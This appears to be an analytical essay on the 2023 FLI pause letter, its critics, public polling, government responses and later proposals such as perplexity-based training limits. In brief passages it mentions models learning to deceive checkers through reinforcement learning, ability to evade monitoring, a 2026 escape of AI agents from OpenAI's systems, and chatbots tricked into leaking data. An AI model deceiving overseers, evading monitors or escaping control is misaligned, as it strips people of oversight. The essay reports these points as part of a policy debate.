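In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data. He wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments of text. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity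 of about 2.1.

Under this proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expected further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. The proposal was part of a wider debate that year about pacing AI development, but it is also relevant to whether FLI chose the right thing to limit.

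A perplexity limit solves part of the problem that Byrnes raised. A company that finds better data or a better algorithm can train a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but the stronger model will also have lower perplexity, which brings the company closer to a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, who thought limiting perplexity was much better than limiting compute for this reason.

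Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He expected companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and warned that this "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also thought companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

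This repeats Byrnes's objection, but it comes from someone who helps run a frontier company and can see where the effort would go. The warning about danger is plausible. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning teaches it to obtain rewards, and a model can sometimes obtain a reward by deceiving whoever checks its work. A shift toward reinforcement learning could make models harder to trust without making them more capable.

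Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. About 52% of the progress would therefore have continued with perplexity frozen, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%.

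On those figures, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months. Companies would have to make everything other than pretraining improve almost twice as fast to fully cancel the slowdown. But Ivanov studied companies that were free to improve their pretraining, and was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading closed models or for companies that could work only on other improvements, so the true slowdown could be much smaller.

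Companies could also cheat. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. A company would look for subtler ways to do this. It is also difficult to compare companies, since each measures loss on its own private code. Kaplan's answer was to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also allowed for other measurements, so the two disagreed mainly about how much to rely on perplexity.

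### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be complete figures for how much compute each frontier company used on pretraining and on reinforcement learning for each model. Epoch AI has a method for separating the gains that come from more compute from those that come from better software, but it requires compute figures for each model, which companies often keep secret. If most of the gains still came from compute once reinforcement learning was included, a limit on total compute would look much better than it does from the pretraining figures alone.

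That would not show whether companies do more research when they cannot scale. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, and researchers could use its logs to check whether staff ran more experiments on smaller models during the pause than before it. The pause was short, so a stronger test would compare American developers with Chinese ones, whose supply of advanced chips the American government has restricted since 2022. If Byrnes is right, the Chinese companies will have improved their efficiency faster, after allowing for what they copied from others.

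OpenAI's loss curve may soon provide a test of overhang. If the company was catching up after two bad years, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up its stored research and spare computing power. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate for another year or two, catching up cannot fully explain the decline.

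## The objection that the letter named the wrong dangers

Byrnes and Altman thought FLI had chosen the wrong activity to stop. Other critics objected to FLI's reasons for a pause. Researchers who study the harm AI already does thought the letter was mostly about imaginary dangers. Some people who feared extinction, and some who were sympathetic to building larger models, complained that FLI had listed extinction alongside propaganda and lost jobs.

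### The statement by the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

The first work FLI cited in the letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings likely words together without understanding them. They warned about biased output and the environmental harm of training. FLI cited the paper to support a sentence about the risks of AI "with human-competitive intelligence". The paper supports the claim that language models can do harm, but not that they rival human intelligence.

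On 31 March 2023 the four replied through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They wrote in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of "so-called AI" come from the people and corporations that deploy it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the three harms they considered most pressing:

- Companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to make products that enrich a few firms.
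- Synthetic text and images reproduce oppression and damage the information that people rely on.
- A few people gain power, which makes inequality worse.

In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they argued that phrases such as "digital minds" lead people to trust a chatbot's answers uncritically and to hold the software responsible for what its makers did. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, for example, talk of a mind that nobody can control makes this sound like a natural disaster. A regulator could instead ask why the company sold a product that gives medical advice. FLI's letter did call for liability for harm caused by AI, but its most memorable lines were about the machines rather than the companies.

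The four also rejected FLI's suggestion that society needs time to adapt. They saw the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", so they did not want to argue about how fast it should go. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021.

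Part of their complaint was about FLI itself, which they called a longtermist organization. Longtermism is the view that people today should give great moral weight to the very large number of people who may live in the distant future. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who thought longtermists had created the problem they now feared: they had presented general AI as a savior, billionaires had believed them, and companies had started building it. Torres may be right about this history, but people who helped create a danger can still be right about how serious it is. The charge also does not apply to the many signers who were motivated by present harms.

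Mitchell's version was more personal. She told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

### A present harm for each future one

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with FLI that misinformation, the effect on work, and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they thought FLI had described the wrong version of each.

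| Risk | The version they found speculative | The version they saw already |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Propagandists use language models to flood the world with lies | People rely on false answers; CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool |
| Work | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Image generators use artists' work without paying them; workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
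| Safety | Humanity loses control to nonhuman minds | Users trick chatbots into leaking confidential details; hackers could take over AI assistants |

Their argument about misinformation was strong in 2023. They argued that distributing propaganda is harder than writing it, and that freely available models had been able to write it for some time without any prominent case of someone using them to do so. CNET, by contrast, had published mistakes in more than half of its automated articles without meaning to deceive anyone.

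Their distinction between security flaws and loss of control has held up less well. The escape of AI agents from OpenAI's systems in 2026 was both a security failure and a small loss of control, and preventing either would have taken much of the same engineering work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accused FLI of "criti-hype", which means criticizing a technology in a way that exaggerates its power and so advertises it. FLI had relied on OpenAI's report of GPT-4's exam results, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied that tests designed for people reveal little about a model's real-world usefulness. That was a fair criticism of the letter's claim about the systems of 2023, but it is no longer a good reason to dismiss FLI's worry about later ones, because language models have since produced groundbreaking mathematics.

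They also thought exaggerated fears gave companies an excuse to keep their models secret, as OpenAI did with many details of GPT-4. A company could say it was protecting the public from propagandists, but the secrecy would make it harder for academics to look for security flaws. FLI's proposal for outside audits would have helped a few chosen auditors but not the much larger number of researchers who might have found flaws.

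Narayanan and Kapoor believed that containing language models the way governments contain nuclear weapons would fail because the models were cheap and getting cheaper. A version of Meta's LLaMA, about as capable as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop. FLI's limit would not have applied to that model, but it shows how soon ordinary people can run what only a large company could build three years earlier. A limit on training can delay the spread of an ability, but probably not for long.

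They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical application. They also suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, though they saw little political will for it. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, worried that Google and Microsoft would dominate the market and that companies were overstating what their products could do. The Federal Trade Commission had warned companies about false claims a month earlier. West said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

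FLI had also asked for liability, audits and watermarks, so its remedies overlapped with its critics' more than the angry tone suggests, and neither plan depended on a pause in training. But FLI wanted new authorities, which legislators would have to create, while existing agencies could already enforce consumer law against products on sale.

### Extinction and job losses in one list

Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint. He called worries about propaganda and jobs "AI safety", and used a deliberately ugly name, "AI NotKillEveryoneism", for the possibility that AI might take control of the future or kill everyone. He thought both were serious, but said a pause meant mostly to protect jobs would be "quite a terrible proposal". He also noted that Max Tegmark had played down the part about jobs. Like Jaan Tallinn, who signed because of existential risk, Tegmark gave a narrower reason for the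 pause than the letter did.

Scott Aaronson asked the signers four questions in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He was working on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI that year but said he spoke only for himself. Though he disagreed with Yudkowsky, he thought Yudkowsky's followers could easily answer all four questions, unlike signers who had been mocking GPT's abilities. One of his readers, Alexis Hunt, then answered them from the perspective of someone concerned with ordinary regulation.

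| Aaronson's question | The answer he gave for Yudkowsky's followers | Hunt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same argument have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet? | No, because AI could become to people what people are to orangutans | It applies to any technology with foreseeable harms that the law is not ready for |
| Why six months? | It is far too short, but better than nothing | It should be 18 months, long enough to write rules and short enough to make governments hurry |
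| When would it be safe to resume? | When people can explain mathematically why their AI will do nothing bad | When regulations cover the foreseeable dangers |
| Were you calling GPT unimpressive until last week? | No, GPT-4 is extremely impressive, which is why it is terrifying | No |

Both sets of answers are coherent, so Aaronson was wrong if he thought that only a fear of extinction could justify a pause. But they imply different conditions for ending one. If a government passed good laws on liability, fraud and labeling after 18 months, Hunt would let the companies resume training. Yudkowsky's followers would not, because no one would know how to control a superhuman AI any better than before. FLI gained signers by giving both kinds of reason, but this made it unclear when the pause should end.

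Aaronson's last question was meant to catch out people who thought GPT-4 was dangerous because it was stupid. He asked whether a smarter GPT-5 would then be safer. It would not necessarily be safer, because people check a better model less. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its users check nine answers out of ten, they miss errors in 1% of its answers. If its successor is wrong only 4% of the time but they check only half its answers, they miss errors in 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about this overreliance on automated systems. Aaronson's argument does work against anyone who thinks that a model's mistakes are the whole danger and that people will stay equally careful.

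Aaronson reported that a friend in academic AI, long skeptical of predictions of doom, had signed the letter because researchers could not keep up. GPT-4 had made their papers on ChatGPT's safety problems obsolete within months. Aaronson joked that a six-month pause might not save civilization but was just long enough to get papers into conferences. Mowshowitz found this too cynical. But the friend had a serious point, because outsiders cannot give the public much warning about a model if its developer replaces it before they finish studying it.

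Aaronson said one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to join those who wanted to slow down, but he still saw too many gaps in the story leading from training GPT-5 to everyone dying. Hunt objected that AI would cause few obvious tragedies and "a lot of statistics", meaning harm spread so thinly that nobody could trace any one case to a model. Someone waiting for a tragedy could miss that kind of harm entirely.

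### Why a pause for both worries won over few critics

Mowshowitz was confident that FLI had combined the two kinds of worry on purpose. He thought a training pause was the only readily available step that would help society prepare for either. Politicians could use the time to prepare for fraud and unemployment while researchers worked on keeping AI under control. Platformer's columnist found this sort of reasoning persuasive. He called the critics' objections "good and necessary" but still supported a brief pause because AI seemed to be changing faster than people could collectively make sense of it.

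Few of the researchers who had raised those objections agreed. Mowshowitz called the letter's mention of jobs and propaganda a "peace offering" and predicted that most people who cared about near-term risks would refuse it.

They had good reasons to refuse, because the pause would have left every existing product on sale, and they thought existing products were doing the damage. That August, Bender and Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. A ban on training a successor to GPT-4 would not have helped someone wrongly arrested because of face recognition, since the police were not using such a model.

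Signing would also have meant endorsing the letter's description of AI. Someone like Moshe Vardi could dislike nearly every line and still sign because they supported its general direction. But Bender and her co-authors could hardly sign, because they thought the description itself did harm by making companies' products sound more powerful than they were.

Bender herself suggested that companies should not set up chatbots as easily accessible sources of false information. Mowshowitz mocked this, asking who the "us" was that would simply turn the thing off. He dismissed the idea too quickly, because a company can withdraw a product, and a government can sometimes make it do so, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. A withdrawal is also easier to verify than a halt to training.

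FLI would probably not have won these critics over by separating extinction from the other dangers. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 did not mention jobs or propaganda, and Narayanan opposed it too. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. A letter about watermarks, liability and outside scrutiny might have attracted both camps, but only if it left out the pause.

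### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that fears of runaway AI had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from real risks. In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called those fears valid long-term concerns but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. In June the journal Nature made a similar case in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It added that tales of all-powerful AI encourage countries to race to develop it and let company executives dominate the discussion of how to regulate it.

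The simplest version of this claim is that people who hear about extinction worry less about AI's other dangers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harm or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

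Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | First measurement | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
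| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The capability figures in the third column come from the February study, and the likelihood and impact figures come from the May study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them remain statistically significant.

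Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and it did not appear again in the June study, which had a larger sample and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about extinction, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. People in the June study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

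In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Mowshowitz took this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her wording fits the evidence better, because participants read five headlines in one sitting, a year after the letter, when many had probably already heard both kinds of warning. They could also give every danger the highest rating, whereas a legislator has limited time to divide between dangers such as extinction and housing discrimination.

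In a later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, 15 times over, drawn from three messages on each of six themes. Each person chose the most and least compelling of each four. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last overall. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but the result counts against the idea that extinction crowds out the public's other worries. It also suggests that FLI was shrewd to mention jobs, even if Mowshowitz was right that this weakened the letter's logic.

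Trippenbach and colleagues consider extinction a real risk and don't want to play it down. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think concern about these issues could create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

Public opinion does not determine what parliaments, agencies and foundations do. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined four ways talk of extinction was supposed to distract such institutions: by increasing hype and investment, giving technology executives more influence, letting companies steer debate toward the future, and leading politicians to write laws about the future. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

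They found the claim largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the growth and the fear. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accepted that there could be some trade-offs and that the British government's AI Safety Summit had emphasized existential risk, but they thought that emphasis was natural for an international meeting.

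Uuk worked for FLI, so he had an interest in the answer, but his examples are easy to check. They show that politicians kept acting on present harms, but not that they did as much as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is what the critics doubt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

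Bender still held this view in May 2026, when, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The claims of power are harder to call unsubstantiated now than they were in 2023. But her point about attention does not depend on whether they are true, since a company can describe a real danger accurately and still benefit if nobody asks about its contractors' pay. Swoboda and colleagues thought using warnings to divert attention would be a risky strategy, because a frightened public is likely to demand more regulation of every kind.

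Researchers could test the institutional claim by counting how much time one legislature's committees gave to discrimination, surveillance and working conditions before and after the spring of 2023. They would have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which made every question about AI more prominent, perhaps by comparing committees that took evidence about extinction with similar ones that did not.

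## Whether the letter helped or harmed its cause

People who feared existential risk began arguing about the letter's likely effects on the day it appeared. Supporters expected it to make worry about AI respectable and to push governments to act. Some critics who shared the worry expected it to waste credibility that safety researchers would need later. The supporters were largely right about the first, but it is much harder to show that the letter led governments to act.

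### What each side expected

Max Tegmark's "key goal" was to let people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, according to *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He thought many were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers".

Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023) started a discussion of the letter on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many AI safety researchers come from this movement. One participant, Chris Leong, supported the letter because he thought it would widen the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as politically reasonable.

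Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that the letter would be a false alarm and would weaken later alarms. MaxRa, a forum participant, had a similar worry. He expected politicians to be much more willing to act once AI's economic and cultural effects were obvious, so he was wary of staking much reputation in 2023 on a proposal that might not be well thought through. Leong saw some validity in complaints about the timing, but pointed out that FLI had already published the letter. He argued that people should support it because it is hard to get them to sign the same thing twice. Another participant, Greg Colbourn, thought that even a much better letter would do less good two months later, because the shock of GPT-4 would have faded.

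Daniel Eth objected to how FLI had prepared the letter. According to Mowshowitz, Eth was not against it once it existed, but thought FLI had made a mistake in how it carried out the petition and should have involved the effective altruism community more. Mowshowitz gave three replies:

- FLI should welcome feedback, but a community that had spent years doing very little should not be able to veto a letter.
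- Consultation might have taken two months, which was a long time in AI that spring. Mowshowitz himself had started writing about AI less than two months earlier.
- The draft would have leaked, because the community's forums are public, and opponents would have attacked it before it had any signatures.

The third reply is the strongest, because someone leaked the letter even though FLI had shown it only to people it wanted to sign. But FLI could have consulted a few more people privately without posting a draft on a forum. They might have warned FLI that few people would believe a promise of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", or that it should check signers' names before displaying them. FLI could have acted on either warning in less than two months.

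Holly Elmore of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an indefinite global halt, doubts that consultation would have improved the letter. In *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) Podcast, she said that FLI would never have published the letter if it had listened to the safety community, and that this would have been "a huge mistake". She was a guest on FLI's own podcast and wanted a much longer pause than FLI did, so she was hardly neutral. But she identified a real problem with asking the community first, since many of its members thought a pause was unrealistic and might have advised FLI to drop the request.

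The people who wanted a better letter did not have one ready. When someone on the forum asked why, MaxRa guessed that the field had not made public campaigning a priority and that some important policy topics depended on one or two very busy people.

### What the public thought of a pause

No company paused in response to the letter. That autumn, Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun", as Meta, Amazon and many smaller companies poured resources into AI. ChatGPT's commercial success explains that rush better than the letter does.

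The public supported a pause more than the companies did. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Forty-one percent strongly supported it, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

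That wording favors a pause because it gives only the signers' reasons. In another poll that spring, YouGov tried three wordings, one with a short statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in effective altruism, then asked 2,444 adults a more neutral question. The organization told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed, described the view of others who disagreed, and adjusted the results to match the American population. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such surveys, also lists a question that YouGov asked for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI.

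| Poll | What people read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause because of "profound risks" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, three wordings | More than 1,000 technology leaders signed | 61% | 19% |
| | Arguments on both sides | 60% | 21% |
| | Only the question | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Some leaders signed; others disagreed | 51% | 25% |
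| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | A "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by about five to one in the first poll and by two to one in the last two. Part of the difference between YouGov and Rethink Priorities may come from the answer options, since 20% of Rethink's respondents said they were neutral. AI Impacts also lists a YouGov result with 80% in favor, but it is so far above the others that it should be set aside until someone explains it. In the other polls, more Americans wanted a pause than opposed one, even when they had heard the arguments against it.

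Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and that 48% expected it to do more good than harm. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Fear of extinction also did not fully explain support for a pause. YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity, yet in Rethink's poll the oldest adults supported a pause most.

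The most recent comparable poll, a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, covered extinction rather than a pause (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The questions are too different from Rethink's to measure a change, but after three years of warnings, a politician who ignored AI would still have lost few votes over it.

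None of this shows that the letter changed anyone's mind. In November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, a poll by Harris and the research organization MITRE found that 82% of Americans supported government regulation of AI. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favor of a federal agency like the one that approves drugs. When Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April, 70% agreed. The letter and GPT-4 both came out between those two polls, so either could explain the 15-point rise. Over the same period, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good fell from 41% in Monmouth's poll to 31% in Rethink's. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have frightened people, and it surveyed only 805 of them. These polls fit Elmore's view that the public "was ready to hear it" better than they fit the view that FLI persuaded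 the public.

### Which government actions owe something to the letter

ChatGPT had been available for four months and GPT-4 for two weeks when the letter appeared, so governments would have paid more attention to AI that spring anyway. The fact that they acted after March 2023 therefore does not show that the letter influenced them. Better evidence would be an official who mentioned the letter, or a policy change that ChatGPT alone does not explain.

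UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, almost immediately used the letter to urge governments to adopt its AI ethics principles faster, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). But those principles are voluntary, and UNESCO's members had agreed on them in 2021. The institute also listed that week's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission as part of the momentum. Marc Rotenberg, who signed the letter, had been preparing the complaint separately, so it shows little more than that people had similar worries at the same time.

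On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published their own open letter. They called some of FLI's statements alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules for the most powerful models and asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a world summit. This is the clearest case of politicians responding to FLI's letter, but they did not endorse the pause. FLI's letter may have helped those who wanted stricter rules, but it did not start the legislative process. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators were already discussing general-purpose models in 2022.

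On 16 May a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. When the pause came up, Altman said that safety tests before training mattered more, and wondered what anyone would do when the six months ended. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said the rest of the world would not wait. The letter clearly gave senators something to ask about. Tegmark went further, telling Albergotti that after the letter "you started getting hearings in the Senate". But another Senate committee had held a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities on 8 March, two weeks before the letter's date, and the May hearing drew attention mainly because Altman, whose company made ChatGPT, was testifying.

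The British government announced a taskforce on large AI models on 13 March, before the letter, and gave it £100 million in April. In June it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chairman. He had signed the letter, and in April he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race toward "God-like AI". Ministers are more likely to have noticed him for the essay than for his signature, which was one of thousands. His appointment matters more as evidence that signing had not made him look like a crank, since a government that wanted Britain to lead in AI gave him an important job.

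British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI safety summit on 7 June. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic two weeks earlier, and the Statement on AI Risk had come out eight days before the announcement. The meeting and the statement were both more recent than the letter and are more likely to have influenced him. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration promising to cooperate on safety, but nobody agreed to limit training.

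On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This was the closest any government came that year to the compute measure that FLI had proposed. FLI used an estimate of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, so a developer could train a new model with four or five times as much computation before having to report it. Developers above the threshold could keep training.

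Biden's executive order on AI did not mention the letter. It required cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers, which resembles a proposal in FLI's policy paper, but President Trump had ordered similar checks in January 2021. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had been struck by fake images of himself, by voice cloning, and by a Mission: Impossible film with a rogue AI as the villain. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers.

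The letter therefore clearly influenced what some politicians said in April and May 2023. It may also have influenced the larger measures, but this is unproven, and two of the processes people credit to it began before it was published.

### FLI's own assessments and other people's

When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". This overstates the letter's role, since the hearing and the taskforce came before the letter. The institute listed the strengthened EU draft, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern, but offered no evidence that the letter had caused them.

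Signers disagreed about what the letter had achieved. Jaan Tallinn said he had wanted to see how people would respond to experts' fears and had found the results "mindblowing". Stuart Russell had once imagined aliens emailing humanity to announce their arrival and getting an out-of-office reply. After the letter, he said, humanity had returned to the office and read the email. Gary Marcus was much gloomier, complaining that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws, and that no major company had committed to disclosing what data it trained its models on.

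Tegmark's view fell between theirs. In an MIT Technology Review interview reprinted by AIPressRoom, he said the letter had clearly moved the Overton window. But he also said the companies were still going "full steam ahead", and he did not expect American policymakers to pass a law that year to rein in the most dangerous work.

Outsiders mostly agreed with him. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that FLI had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down, because the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about it. Axios also noted that FLI had changed its aim. Anthony Aguirre, by then its executive director, called the British summit process the best hope for "slowing down" AI. He dismissed the voluntary safety promises the White House had obtained from companies as "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for American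 legislation in 2024, but Congress passed none on frontier AI that year.

Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, made a more careful claim a year after the letter. He wrote that it had "sparked a global debate", and he applauded Biden's order, the Bletchley declaration and the EU AI Act without saying the letter had produced them. He also admitted that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that the technology had advanced faster than the rules. FLI's newsletter that day was more cheerful, with Akhil describing "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". Aguirre's essay is the better guide because he reported the lack of a slowdown as well as the policy progress.

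Both FLI and the letter's signers had an obvious interest in claiming success. FLI, as a nonprofit, needed to show potential donors and supporters that its work mattered. Alessandro Perilli told Struckman and Kupiec in spring 2023 that the letter had been "the only way" to get so much attention from the press and regulators. He may have been right about the press, but the Statement on AI Risk soon attracted a great deal of coverage with a single sentence that did not call for a pause, so a dramatic request was not the only way.

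### Whether the letter cost its supporters credibility

If Aschenbrenner was right to fear that people would see the letter as a false alarm and hold it against its authors, later warnings from the same circles should have received less attention. At first they received more. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed the letter, but they signed the extinction statement two months later. Hogarth got his job the month after that.

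The prediction looked more accurate in late 2025. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that people who warn of catastrophe had helped shape AI policy under Biden but were by then on the defensive, partly because of talk of an AI bubble. This was mostly due to events of the previous six months and expectations about how fast AI would improve, though someone could see it as a result of earlier false alarms. Very few people would have needed to remember the 2023 letter to become more skeptical. By the summer of 2026 the warnings were back, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed one.

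FLI had argued that nobody could be confident the next models would be safe, and years without a catastrophe do not refute that argument. It had not predicted that the next model would cause a disaster. But readers who saw only the headlines may well have thought it had, and they could reasonably feel that the prediction had failed when GPT-4's successors arrived and no disaster followed. Aschenbrenner's worry is therefore more plausible about the general public than about policymakers who read the letter.

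Reid Hoffman thought the letter had hurt its cause among AI developers. He told Axios that FLI had been "virtue signaling", as if only its signers truly cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the people it needed to persuade. "It hurts the cause," he said. Hoffman had money in an AI company, but his point does not depend on his motives. Developers did avoid the word "pause". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that he had talked to many signers of the July 2026 statement and that "they don't want a pause". They wanted governments to build the means to slow AI down later.

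This could mean that the letter discredited the word "pause" among people inside the companies. It could equally mean that employees rarely ask their employer to stop work immediately, with or without the letter. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, but both could be true. At least one sympathetic reader, Mowshowitz, later turned against the letter.

On the evidence so far, the letter did not leave the public or governments unwilling to listen. Any harm it did was to the specific request for a pause and to FLI's standing with developers, and nobody has measured either.

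### How to separate the letter from the technology

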